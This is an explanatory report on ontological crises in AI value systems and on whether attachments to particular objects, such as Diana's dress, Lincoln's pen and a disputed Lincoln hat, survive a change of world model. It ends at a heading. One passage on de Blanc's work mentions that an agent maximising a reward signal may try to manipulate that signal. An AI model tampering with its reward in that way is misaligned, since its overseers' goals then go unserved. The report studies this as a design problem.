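# Particular Things Valued for Their Own Sake: A Limit on Recovering Values by Function After a Change of World Model

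## Recovering values after a change of world model, and valuing a thing for its own sake

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to things that its picture of the world no longer contains. An ontology, or world model, is the set of things, properties and laws an agent uses to describe the world. Agents revise their world models when they learn, for example, that heat is motion, or that bacteria cause a disease they had blamed on bad air. Most revisions change only what an agent expects to happen, but some also affect what it cares about. The agent then has to work out what, if anything, the old value applies to in the new world model. The term comes from research on artificial agents, but people face ontological crises too. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the clear human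 example.

One natural way to recover a value after a change of world model is to ask what the value was for and attach it to whatever now serves that purpose. This report calls that functional recovery. It suits values that people hold for the sake of something else. It offers much less to someone who loved a particular person, revered a particular god or treasured a particular painting for their own sake, and would have refused any equivalent. Philosophers have long discussed these attachments in work on final value, love and irreplaceability. How much of such an attachment can survive a change of world model is a question for both that literature and the work on recovering values.

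### The ontological crisis

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the problem. De Blanc assumes an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world that the agent's ontology allows, with higher numbers for better states. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's first ontology, the goal is a function U from O₀ to the real numbers, and U is undefined outside O₀.

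De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and is meant to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its score depends on the temperature, which in classical physics depends on the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental. Its new set of states, O₁, may not refer to atoms. The utility function U returns no number for a state from O₁, so the agent cannot tell whether one outcome is better than another, even though it now has a better account of the world.

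The agent needs a rule for reading its old goal in new terms. More observation will not supply one, because the agent does not lack information about the region, and it has not changed its mind about temperature either. De Blanc proposes one such rule, a mathematical mapping from the states of the new model to those of the old. A related problem in AI research is called ontology mismatch, which *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* defines as the problem of translating human concepts and values into the ontology of a neural network. It differs from a crisis in that the two ontologies belong to different minds, not to one mind at different times.

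De Blanc also considers avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal over its inputs alone, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever physics the agent believes in. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, works this way, maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world around it. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Someone could likewise decide that all they ever wanted from a friend was a certain feeling. No discovery about friends would then trouble them, but the value would no longer concern the friend.

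The temperature case is easy in that almost anyone would say the agent should keep the region at the same temperature. The difficulty is finding a general rule that gives this answer. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes the broader complaint that writers on the subject typically choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. A remedy that works on such examples may still fail in cases where nobody has a ready answer.

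### Functional recovery

De Blanc closes his paper by suggesting that researchers find out how humans reinterpret their values in new ontologies. Functional recovery, a four-step procedure, is one plausible account of how humans do this.

1. Name the thing that the agent valued in the old world model.
2. Ask what the thing was for: what did the agent want it to bring about or protect?
3. If the new world model contains the answer, stop. If it does not, ask the same question about the answer, and repeat.
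4. Attach the value to whatever brings about that answer in the new model.

Richard Ngo's essay *Science-informed normativity* describes how people once explained fire and disease by spirits and curses, later by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria. They still use some old concepts, such as absolute space and time, as approximations, and have added new ones, such as dark matter. Suppose a town council spends heavily on keeping its streets free of miasma, the bad air that physicians once blamed for epidemics, and then learns that miasma doesn't exist. The council wanted miasma-free streets in order to prevent illness. Illness is also part of the new model, so the council doesn't need to ask what preventing it was for, and can turn to whatever prevents illness now, such as clean water. Nothing of value is lost, because the council valued miasma-free streets only as a means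 of preventing illness.

The stopping rule in the third step keeps the recovered value close to the old one, because the council stops asking at the first answer that the new model contains. If the council had kept asking, it might have arrived at happiness, and a brass band would then have been an alternative to the waterworks.

The procedure works only if the old value had a purpose, as distinct from a ground or a cause. Any of the three could answer the question "why do you care about this?" A purpose is what the thing is supposed to bring about, a ground is what about the thing makes it worth caring for, and a cause is how somebody came to care.

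The political philosopher G. A. Cohen kept one eraser throughout his academic career. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, quotes Cohen's remark that he would hate to lose it even if he could easily replace it with another of the same off-round shape and dingy colour. Cohen could give a ground for caring about the eraser, namely that it was his and had its particular history. But this ground doesn't identify any further thing that the eraser served and that a new world model might contain under another description. The eraser's only function was to rub out pencil marks, so functional recovery would select a better eraser instead of the one Cohen valued.

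Writers on AI call a value of this sort "terminal", meaning that the agent holds it for its own sake. The questioning ends at the second step because there is no answer to pass on to the third. One can always force another answer by insisting that the eraser gave Cohen comfort and that he valued it for that comfort. Some attachments may turn out to be like that on inspection, and then it is right for functional recovery to dissolve them. But treating every attachment this way repeats the shortcut of defining a goal over inputs. If Cohen had valued the eraser only for comfort, a convincing duplicate or a pill would have served, but he said that a duplicate would not make up for the loss.

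### Rescue by composition

*Rescuing the utility function*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory site Arbital, proposes a different remedy. Suppose people valued warmth as an end. They want the world outside them to be warm, just as people want their friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for a false belief that they are. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Some people might conclude with horror that there is no heat, only particles without temperature and nerves that misfire when the particles strike them. Yudkowsky recommends calmly concluding instead that heat is made of these parts and that warm water still contains it. He says that a person who feels nothing when picturing fast-moving particles should make a habit of imagining warmth along with them, because human feelings are tied to an inborn picture of the world,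 and there was no reason to expect physics to match that picture at its lowest level.

The general rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y inherits X's role in the agent's values. To apply this rule, the agent has to know what X is made of, but not what purpose X served. The rule can therefore fully preserve a final value, such as warmth in the example, which served no further purpose. Functional recovery cannot do this. De Blanc's agent could also use the rule if someone could say what in the quantum description makes up the motion of atoms.

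Arbital presents the rule as a default norm that can be modified. For example, if people had treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing, they would discover that the two are physically different and have to decide whether both inherit the value. Consistency does not require anyone to adopt the rule, because an agent that had erased every feeling about warmth would be consistent, and so would an agent that valued disordered kinetic energy. The argument for the rule is addressed to people who are not yet in either state, and it rests on the intuition that it would not be especially sensible to end up caring about nothing.

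People who agree that a value should survive a change of world model may still disagree about what it applies to afterward. In an example from *Science-informed normativity*, two people who make sacrifices to avoid coercing others come to think of the self as a collection of subagents with different concerns. One decides that using guilt to make the rest of oneself comply is also coercion, and tries to stop. The other continues to apply the value only to other people. Both started from nearly the same value and accepted the same new model, and neither made an obvious mistake.

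Composition has two limits for particular things. The first is that the old item must be present in the new model under some description. Suppose people had come to believe that what they valued was caloric, the fluid that an earlier theory identified with heat. Kinetic theory contains nothing that caloric could consist of. Arbital advises them to rewind, which means dropping the theory about the fluid, returning to the feeling for warmth that came before it, and attaching that feeling to the new physics. It advises against looking for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. The entry treats a morality founded on God's commands in the same way. By contrast, a belief in private property that nobody reached through a factual error could plausibly move to a physics of atoms with its reasoning intact. Rewinding works where there is an earlier, more general feeling to return to. An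 attachment to one individual may have no such feeling behind it, since it may have begun with that individual.

The other limit arises because heat is a kind of thing, and any instance of it serves equally well. When the rule is applied to an individual, it can be read in two ways. Suppose a statue turns out to consist of atoms in a certain arrangement. If Y is that kind of arrangement, a duplicate with the same arrangement also inherits the statue's value, and the owner's preference for the original is lost. If Y is these particular atoms, with their past, the preference survives, but the new model must have some way to identify these atoms and track them through time. Quantum physics, as de Blanc describes it, may not even contain the atoms.

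### Two distinctions in value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives "in itself", "for its own sake", "as such" and "in its own right" as traditional ways of explaining intrinsic value, and defines extrinsic value as value that is not intrinsic. These phrases conflate two questions that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) separate in *A Distinction in Value*.

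A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Value can also be classified by what it depends on. Following the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count value as intrinsic when it depends on the thing's internal properties, so an exact duplicate would have it too. Extrinsic value depends at least partly on the thing's relations to other things. For many treasured objects, the relation that matters is provenance, the history that ties an object to its maker, its owners and past events.

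The two distinctions are independent, so they allow for extrinsic final value, which *A Distinction in Value* defines as final value that things or persons have because of their relations. The paper argues against an older tradition that held that final value must be intrinsic. Cohen's eraser is at least a candidate for extrinsic final value.

| Example | What is it good for the sake of? | What does the value depend on? |
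|---|---|---|
| An umbrella | Keeping dry (instrumental) | Its shape and material, but also rain and someone to shelter (extrinsic) |
| A banknote | Buying things (instrumental) | Who issued it; a perfect counterfeit lacks the value (extrinsic) |
| A pleasant experience, as hedonists see it | Itself (final) | How it feels (intrinsic) |
| Cohen's eraser | Itself (final) | Its years with Cohen (extrinsic) |

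No row pairs instrumental with intrinsic value, because the usefulness of a means depends on circumstances outside it. The banknote's value depends on its history, as the eraser's does, but any other genuine note of the same denomination will do. The pleasant experience is good for its own sake, but another that felt exactly the same would be just as good. So neither history nor final value is enough to explain why someone turns down an equivalent.

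### Irreplaceability

Uniqueness does not explain it either. Everything has its own history and so is unique in some respect, which means an account that made unique things irreplaceable would wrongly make everything irreplaceable. Matthes calls this the proliferation problem. When someone steals his umbrella, he says, he wants a replacement. The new umbrella is a different object, but it is just as good, and good in the same way, so he has nothing to regret apart from the nuisance.

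His test, which builds on this, is that an object is irreplaceable, in a sense that matters, if and only if every candidate substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way as the original. A candidate substitute is anything that might plausibly be valuable in that way. A spoon isn't a candidate to replace a portrait, so its failure to replace one doesn't show that portraits are irreplaceable.

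The test concerns the way in which a thing is valuable, not how valuable it is. Matthes supposes that two Andy Warhol silk screens from the same series are valuable in precisely the same way. If so, neither is irreplaceable, and a collector should accept one for the other, other things being equal, though it would still be very bad to burn either one.

Irreplaceability also differs from having no price. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both. An owner may have good reason to sell an irreplaceable painting. Taking the money does not show that the money and the painting are valuable in the same way, since one scale can measure values of quite different kinds. Two things are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. One can judge that two things are valuable in different ways without any view on which is better. The philosopher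 Joseph Raz, whom Matthes quotes, allows that a replacement may be better than the original but good for different reasons.

Matthes points out that irreplaceability alone gives nobody a reason to hold on to a thing. Someone can own an irreplaceable painting and simply prefer a different one; refusing substitutes makes sense only for someone who already has a reason to value this painting. Matthes also thinks it inappropriate to value an object as irreplaceable when other things in fact have the same value. If a collector believes that her Warhol is the only print of its kind and then learns of a second, she has less reason to refuse an exchange, even though her own print hasn't changed.

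### What a new world model can do to a valued particular

Suppose a woman wears a ring because it was her grandmother's. A new world model may change the description of the ring's parts, as when she learns that gold consists of atoms, and later that atoms are not fundamental. If she can still identify this piece of gold and its past in the new physics, composition fully handles the case, because her attachment never depended on what gold is ultimately made of.

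The new model may instead show that the ring's history was false. Suppose the grandmother lost her ring and a jeweller supplied this one after the funeral. The ring is intact and nobody doubts which ring it is, but the reason the woman valued it is gone. Composition carries over the ring but not that reason. She might come to value the ring because she has worn it herself for twenty years, but that would be a second attachment to the same object, and she could reasonably feel that she had lost the first.

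A new model may also leave the identity of the valued thing unsettled. *Science-informed normativity* notes that people mostly describe the world in terms of objects that persist over time, and it takes up the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. An egoist who accepts the argument no longer has the concept of his one future self. According to the essay, a reasonable egoist will then start to place some value on the experiences of people who are partially him. Concern for pleasure can be divided among people like this because pleasure comes in amounts, but attachment to a particular thing is hard to divide. Suppose the ring was melted with other gold and made into three rings, and the best account of sameness makes each of them partly the old ring. If the woman divided her devotion equally among the three, it isn't clear that what she felt for each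 would still be devotion to her grandmother's ring.

Finally, the new model may remove the thing. In the second half of the nineteenth century, some astronomers believed in Vulcan, a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, whose pull would explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. General relativity explained the oddity without it. Nothing in the new model was Vulcan under another description, so composition could not recover the value. Function could recover it for an astronomer who had wanted Vulcan as an explanation, because relativity filled that role. But relativity could not replace Vulcan for an astronomer who had grown fond of the planet itself, and a worshipper whose god turns out not to exist may be in the same position. Keeping the old attachment unaltered is also hard to defend. *Science-informed normativity* suggests that most people would call it irrational to say both that "souls"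 is no longer a meaningful concept and that one still values people's souls.

An attachment to a particular thing survives a change of world model intact when the agent has the same object in the new model, values it for the same reason, and still refuses substitutes for it. An agent can keep some of these without the others. The woman with the jeweller's ring has the same object and may go on refusing substitutes out of habit, but she no longer has her old reason. If she turns instead to a locket that really was her grandmother's, she keeps the reason but changes the object. The collector who learns of a second print keeps her object and most of her reason for valuing it, but no longer has grounds for refusing a swap. Functional recovery gives up the refusal of substitutes from the start, because it works by finding a substitute.

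## Princess Diana's dress and Lincoln's pen

Cohen's eraser mattered to hardly anyone except Cohen. Philosophers who defend extrinsic final value more often argue from objects that many people would treasure. The two standard examples are a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales, and the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, his order freeing slaves in the rebel states. If people treasure these objects as a means to something further, we can use functional recovery to look for another means. But if they treasure them for their own sake because of their history, functional recovery has no purpose to carry over, and whether the value can be recovered depends entirely on whether that history still holds in the new world model.

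### Moore's isolation test

G. E. Moore would have denied that history could give an object final value, because he held that the value a thing has for its own sake depends only on its internal properties. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he proposed testing for such value by imagining that the thing exists entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. He wanted to identify mere means, which seem good only because people cannot do without them. A loaf of bread in an otherwise empty universe would have no value because it would feed nobody. Moore thought beauty would keep some value even alone.

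The dress does badly on this test. A universe that contains only the dress does not contain Diana, so only its cloth, cut and colour remain, and a good copy would share those. But imagining the dress alone removes its history along with its usefulness, so the test does not show which of the two its value depended on. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen make a similar reply to the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who argued in 1965 that a rare stamp has no value for its own sake because the post office could destroy its value without touching it, by printing a few hundred million more. Beardsley assumes that final value must rest on properties the stamp would keep when the copies appeared, which is what the two sides disagree about.

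They also ask why internal properties should matter so much, since these need not be permanent. A ship's colour is internal to it, so a value that depended on the colour would be intrinsic, but a coat of paint could end it. By contrast, a dress that once belonged to Diana will always have that history, whatever happens to the fabric. Its owner can lose this reason for treasuring it only by discovering that the dress never belonged to Diana.

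### Korsgaard's coat, Kagan's pen and O'Neill's wilderness

Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) was an early challenge to Moore. According to Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Korsgaard distinguishes how we value things (as ends or as means) from how things have value (in themselves or from some other source). Philosophers had conflated the two distinctions by treating "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. Separating them allows for things that people value as ends but whose goodness comes from another source.

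Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it gave better protection, and someone might list a mink coat with travel and peace of mind among the things they had always wanted. So the coat is more than a means of keeping warm. Yet Korsgaard thought it absurd to call the coat good in itself, because its value depends on a complicated set of physiological, economic and symbolic conditions. For example, nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold.

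Korsgaard, following Kant, traced such value to people, who make an end good by taking an interest in it or rationally choosing it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this does not refute Moore's view, because "source" is ambiguous. It may mean whatever confers value on a thing, or the features for which people value it. Suppose a collector's liking makes a pebble valuable, and she likes it for being smooth and round. The value comes from her, but it depends on the pebble's internal properties, so an exactly similar pebble would have it too. They compare this with chess, where human conventions make it possible for a move to be legal, but a player shows that a particular move is legal by pointing to the position on the board.

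They add that people who act for a thing's own sake do not normally cite their own desires as reasons. Someone who carries the dress out of a burning house would explain that it was Diana's and would not mention being fond of it. Even if attitudes confer value, the value need not end where the fondness does, because people can have attitudes toward situations in which they would have felt differently. An owner might think that the dress would have deserved care even if she had never heard of Diana.

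A change of world model can leave a person's reason for treasuring the dress intact. If she becomes convinced that all value comes from human attitudes, she has learned something about what confers value on the dress, but nothing about the dress itself. If she instead learns that someone other than Diana wore it, she finds that the dress lacks the feature she valued it for.

Answering Moore requires a case in which the features themselves are relations. John O'Neill offered one in 1992, that of a person who might value a wilderness because humans have never touched it. Shelly Kagan offered another in 1998, that of a pen once used to do great good. That use ended long ago, but Kagan suggests that people can now reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of what it was used to do. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker quotes Kagan's view that "the world is richer for the existence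 of the pen". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen added the examples of Princess Diana's dress, Napoleon's hat and a gun from the battle of Verdun.

### Whether the dress is a means to a connection

The dress might still be only a means to a connection with Diana, which someone who idolises her may want. In that case, the connection has final value and the dress is merely useful. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen raise this objection themselves. They reply that the wish for a connection may help explain why the admirer came to care about the dress without being the purpose for which she values it. They compare the dress to wilderness, which people can value even if they could never go there and so never come into contact with anything untouched.

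This reply shows that an admirer need not treat the dress as a means, though presumably some do. One way to tell the difference is to ask what an admirer would accept in its place. Suppose the owner of the dress inherits a box of long, personal letters from Diana, which give her a much closer connection to Diana than the dress did. If she valued the dress only as a means to that connection, she no longer needs it and won't mind if it decays. If she valued the dress for its own sake, she will still want somebody to look after it, perhaps in a museum she doesn't expect to visit.

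The same difference decides whether functional recovery applies. Suppose both kinds of owner learn that Diana never had the dress. The one who wanted a connection to Diana can ask what the dress was for, find that the answer still makes sense in her new world model, and turn to the letters instead. She has lost nothing that mattered to her except some money. The other owner has no answer to that question. She valued the dress because it was Diana's, which is not a function that something else could serve.

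But she may be able to look for other things of which the same is true. Diana had many dresses, and if all that matters is that Diana owned them, each may be valuable in the same way. By Matthes's test, none would then be irreplaceable, though all would have final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that if many of Napoleon's hats survive, each may be worth considerably less. Kagan's pen is different because it is special for having been used to sign the Proclamation, and no other pen was. An argument for extrinsic final value is therefore not an argument for irreplaceable value, which the philosopher Gwen Bradford analyses separately.

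Langton describes an attachment that fits neither kind of owner. Rudolph values his wedding ring for its link with his marriage, neither for its own sake nor as a means to some effect. Functional recovery does poorly with Rudolph too, since the ring does not bring about his marriage. But if he loses it, he and his wife can buy another and agree to treat it as their wedding ring, whereas Diana can no longer do anything comparable for a dress.

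### Reducing the value of the dress to the value of a state

Moore's defenders can accept that the dress matters because of Diana and still deny that it has extrinsic final value. They say that, strictly speaking, the value belongs to a state of affairs, namely the existence of the dress that belonged to Diana. Diana is external to the dress, but the state of affairs includes both, so its value depends only on its internal features, as Moore required.

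One reason for wanting this reduction is that philosophers have a well-developed logic for sentences of the form "it is good that …", which applies to states and not to dresses. Another is that if only states have value, the value of a whole is easier to compute from the values of its parts, because the parts are all of one sort. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find a more compelling reason in the link between value and preference. A person who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple. If being valuable means being worth preferring or promoting, then only states can be valuable. De Blanc's agent is built on the same assumption, since its utility function assigns numbers to states of the world.

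They answer that the reduction reverses the explanation. If it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They also doubt that the existence of every valuable thing is valuable. Kant denied this of beauty, and they think people may want to preserve the dress without believing that it makes the world better. They disagree here with Kagan, who thinks that the pen makes the world better.

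The reduction also leaves it unclear which state matters. It could be the dress's existence, or its continued existence given that it already exists, which is close to G. A. Cohen's defence of existing value. Or perhaps nothing about its existence is good, and it would only be bad if the dress ceased to exist, or if someone wilfully destroyed it. These options have different practical implications. For example, someone who objects only to wilful destruction would object to arson but not to a fire started by lightning.

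Their last reply, on the link with preference, is that preferring and promoting are not the only ways to respond to value. They quote Marcia Baron, who argues that some values should be produced as much as possible and others should be honoured. Wilderness is something to protect, and the dress is something to cherish and preserve. If cherishing is a proper response to value, and people cherish things rather than states, the main motive for the reduction disappears.

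Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, defends a more careful version. He points out that an end is a goal, and that only states can be goals. A shipbuilder's goal is to build a ship, and no one can aim at the ship itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept this, and say that "value as an end" is a misleading name for what they mean. But Tucker gives up Moore's claim that a thing is good when its existence is good, because Derek Parfit objected that there would be nothing good in the continued existence of great artworks that no one could ever see. Tucker instead appeals to a state that contains the features that make the thing good. For a painting, this state might be people seeing and appreciating it.

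For the dress, the corresponding state is that it belonged to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had considered a similar suggestion from Ingmar Persson and found it strange, since hardly anyone thinks that state of affairs is valuable. A more practical difficulty is that it will still be true that the dress belonged to Diana after someone burns it, so a person who valued only that state would have no reason to save the dress from the fire. One could expand the state to include the dress's survival, but that again raises the question of which state is meant.

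The reduction makes surprisingly little difference to functional recovery. Suppose it succeeds, and all the value lies in the state of affairs that this dress, which was Diana's, exists. No copy, however good, could bring about that state, so valuing the state rules out substitutes as firmly as valuing the dress did.

It weakens only if someone rewrites the state in general terms, such as "a dress of Diana's exists", which any of her dresses would satisfy. Moore went further, requiring that intrinsic value depend only on qualities and not on which individuals have them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not build this into their definition, but they agree that value depends on qualities in this way. So they would have to say that if a distant planet had an exact double of Diana who had lived exactly the same kind of life, the double's dress would be as valuable as Diana's. They need not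 say this of a copy somebody sewed last year, which has no such history.

### Zimmerman's and Tucker's objections

Michael Zimmerman defends Moore by appealing to explanation. When someone asks why pleasure is good, he says, there is no informative answer; it is just good as such. He takes this to be the mark of final value, which explains other values and which no further value explains. The dress lacks this mark, since anyone asked why it is valuable will mention Diana. Zimmerman infers that its value derives from the state of its having belonged to her. He also answers the point about cherishing. We may admire John for a display of courage, and admire the display for its own sake, without admiring John for his own sake. Perhaps people treasure the dress in the same derivative way.

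The inference from "valuable because of Diana" to "valuable for the sake of something else" is doubtful because it treats the reason something is valuable as a purpose it serves. If explaining a value were enough to make it derivative, people could value something for its own sake only when they could not say what was good about it. A music lover who learned to describe what she admired in a quartet would then stop valuing it for its own sake, which is hard to believe.

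Tucker's argument in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* is more direct. He calls those who think that final value can depend on external features conditionalists, and tries to show that their own accounts of final value rule out their favourite examples. On one account, final value is value that a thing does not have because something else has value. Against the pen, Tucker argues:

1. If the pen has final value, this is because it had instrumental value, as Kagan himself says.
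2. If the pen had instrumental value, this is because something else has value.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else has value.

On this account, then, the pen has no final value. Neither does the coat, because Korsgaard makes its value depend partly on its use. Tucker argues that the dress would surely lose its value if Diana had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of her life and actions. He then repeats the argument for two other accounts of final value, one based on whether people can fittingly care about a thing for its own sake and the other on whether the thing contributes directly to the value of the world. He admits that the argument does not clearly work against O'Neill's example of wilderness.

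Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen can grant much of this. They say that a relic's final value comes from the importance of something else, which need not be good. In their example of a gun from Verdun, people can consider the gun a relic of great significance and the battle a catastrophe. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen deny that this dependence makes the relic a means. In their sense, a thing's value is final if the thing is not simply conducive to, or necessary for, something else of value. Kagan's pen can meet this condition, unlike a kitchen knife, because people still treasure the pen even though it no longer serves a practical purpose.

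Tucker replies that if "final" means only "not instrumental", then conditionalists have not contradicted Moore, who never held that all non-instrumental value is intrinsic. Being a good toaster, for example, is a kind of goodness that is neither value as a means nor value as an end. This is a fair point about the dispute with Moore, but it does not solve the problem for functional recovery. Tucker thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, the capacity to evoke someone's sentiments. He says a thing can have this value even if it brings about nothing else worth having, so on his view, too, there may be no purpose to recover.

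His diagnosis does matter when a history turns out to be false. A fake that everyone believes in evokes the same sentiments as the real thing, so if sentimental value is only the capacity to evoke them, the fake has just as much of it until someone exposes it. On Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's view, the owner was wrong about the fake's value all along. Accounts of sentimental value can also include a standard of correctness. In *On Sentimental Value*, on the Blog of the APA, Gaïa Vu Ngoc discusses Levi Tenen's proposal that warranted love or admiration for a person gives us reason to value related objects for their own sake. Vu Ngoc objects that the proposal would deny sentimental value to the keepsakes of someone who loves a morally reprehensible person, however much they mean to her.

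### The dress as molecules, and the dress that was never Diana's

An owner who comes to think of the dress as molecules need not lose anything, like the woman who learned that her grandmother's ring consists of atoms. The dress's history can carry over too, because Diana also consists of molecules, and her owning the dress consists in facts about people, shops and agreements, which consist in facts about molecules. Attaching the value to the particular molecules now in the dress would be a mistake, because some of these arrived after Diana's time, and some of the original ones left when she had it cleaned. The history belongs to the dress, which can exchange molecules and remain the same dress.

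If the owner learns instead that Diana never had the dress, she still has the object but not her reason for treasuring it, like the woman who discovers that a jeweller supplied her ring. She could keep the dress for its beauty, but then a copy would do as well.

### The stovepipe hat

In practice, people seldom learn with such certainty that an object's history is false. In 2007 a private foundation that supported the Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum in Illinois bought about 1,500 Lincoln items from the collector Louise Taper for $23 million. The centrepiece was a $6.5 million stovepipe hat that Lincoln had supposedly owned. Samuel Wheeler, the state historian, later investigated the hat, and his December 2019 report accompanies the library and museum's *Update on research into stovepipe hat*.

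The hat's provenance rested on a 1958 affidavit in which Clara Waller claimed that Lincoln had given the hat to her father-in-law, William Waller, in Washington during the Civil War. In 2012 a newspaper reporter asked why Waller, an Illinois farmer, would have gone to Washington during the war. The museum's curator answered with a different story, in which Waller got the hat in Illinois in 1858, during Lincoln's debates with Stephen Douglas. The curator admitted taking something of a liberty with the date. The new story was perhaps more plausible, but it contradicted the affidavit, which was the main reason for connecting the hat with Lincoln.

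Later inquiries did not settle the matter. In 2013, reviewers from the Smithsonian and the Chicago History Museum judged the affidavit insufficient by itself and encouraged the museum to consider asking the seller to take the hat back if it found no better documentation. The FBI looked for DNA and found only traces consistent with recent handling. Wheeler found two letters in which Clara Waller wrote that William had spied for the Union and had traded hats with Lincoln in Washington. That would explain the journey, and Wheeler thought it plausible that William had been some kind of agent, but he could not confirm it and found no records linking the hat to Lincoln.

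The museum's administrators halted his research before he reached a conclusion, and he wrote that his report did not determine whether Lincoln had owned the hat. Press accounts have been less careful. iNFOnews.ca's *Lincoln’s blood-stained gloves from the night of his assassination among 144 artifacts*, an Associated Press story from 2025, summarises the study as finding no evidence that the hat was Lincoln's, but the affidavit and the letters are weak evidence that it was.

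According to an Associated Press report in Capitol Fax (2020), the foundation did not plan to seek a refund. It took the collection back from the museum in 2022, and WTAX, a local radio station, reported that the hat went too. The foundation auctioned 144 items in May 2025 to pay off its debt, but the hat was not among them. The Lincoln Presidential Foundation's *Statement on the Auction* (2025) says it kept about 1,400 others, presumably including the hat. Pieces that appeared to be Taper's came up for sale again in March 2026. The foundation would not confirm that they were its own, and WGLT's *Foundation's role a mystery as Lincoln artifacts are poised to be auctioned* (2026) does not mention a hat among them.

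The hat's history is neither established nor refuted, so its admirers have to respond to a probability. A buyer interested in ticket sales can do this by paying less, but reverence is harder to adjust. A visitor who thinks there is a one in five chance that the hat was Lincoln's can't easily give it a fifth of the reverence due to the real thing. Even so, throwing the hat away would be reckless, because it would carry a one in five chance of destroying something Lincoln wore. So there is still reason to preserve the hat when doubts about its history make reverence inappropriate. This supports Baron's view that value calls for different kinds of response. We are likely to miss this point if we treat promoting a state as the only response.

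The hat can also acquire a new use. Ray LaHood, who chaired the library's board, spoke of deciding how it could best help to educate visitors. A museum can use a hat of doubtful origin to teach people about provenance, perhaps better than it could with a genuine one. This is a reasonable plan for the museum, which always had educational purposes, but it does not replace what mattered to visitors who had stood in front of the hat because they believed Lincoln wore it. If he did not, they would naturally say that they had been wrong about the hat, and it would be odd for them to say that it was precious until newspapers reported the doubts. That fits the account of Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen better than one on which the hat's value consisted in its power to move them.

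### The coat and its usefulness

The final value of Korsgaard's mink coat depends on the coat's usefulness rather than its past. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe this as a somewhat paradoxical case, in which usefulness is a precondition of final value. Usefulness alone does not make a coat valuable for its own sake, since parkas are useful too and are not valued that way. Warmth is not what the owner ultimately cares about either, since she would not trade the coat for a warmer parka. But if coats did not keep people warm, she would have no reason to want this one in the way she does. Korsgaard says the same of handsome china and enamelled frying pans.

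Functional recovery goes wrong here by treating one real function of the coat as the whole of its value, an error that is easy to overlook. Asked what the coat is for, the owner can truthfully answer that it keeps her warm. Almost any new world model will contain warmth, so the procedure stops at once and recommends the parka. Ignoring function altogether would correct the mistake for Cohen's eraser, but not for the coat, because the coat's function is a condition on which its value depends.

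Suppose physiologists discovered that fur does not keep people warm and that its wearers had only imagined the effect. The owner's coat would be as soft and well made as before, and nobody would have deceived her about where it came from. But it might well seem to her more like a costume than a coat, and she might no longer care for it in the same way. What could end the coat's final value depends on whether the coat must still be useful or need only have been useful once. People treasure old sextants that no navigator needs, and Kagan's pen has not been used since the nineteenth century. If past usefulness is enough, only a discovery about the past could end the coat's final value. If the coat must still be useful, a warmer climate could end its final value without any change of world model.

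The coat is also much easier to replace than the pen. Someone who has always wanted a mink coat usually has no particular one in mind, and another of the same quality would please her just as much. To carry this value into a new world model, an agent would have to keep track of both the kind of coat and the need for coats. An agent that tracked only the need would buy parkas, and one that tracked only the kind might keep buying mink coats for people who no longer felt the cold.

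## An original painting and its exact copy

Suppose a machine makes a copy of Vermeer's *View of Delft* that matches the original in every internal property, down to the cracks in the paint, so that every viewer has the same experience in front of either canvas. By Moore's standard, the two paintings are equally valuable for their own sake. They differ only in their history, since Vermeer never worked on the copy.

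The museum knows which object has the history it cares about, unlike the admirers of Lincoln's supposed hat. It has to decide whether that history still matters when a copy can do everything else the original does. If the painting was only a means of giving people a certain experience, functional recovery would let the museum sell the original and hang the copy. Anyone who objects has to say what would be missing. The objection may also depend on having a world model that tracks the histories of particular objects. If an agent came to describe the world purely in terms of patterns, with no record of what had happened to which object, it isn't clear that the agent could state a preference for the original.

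### Van Meegeren's false Vermeers

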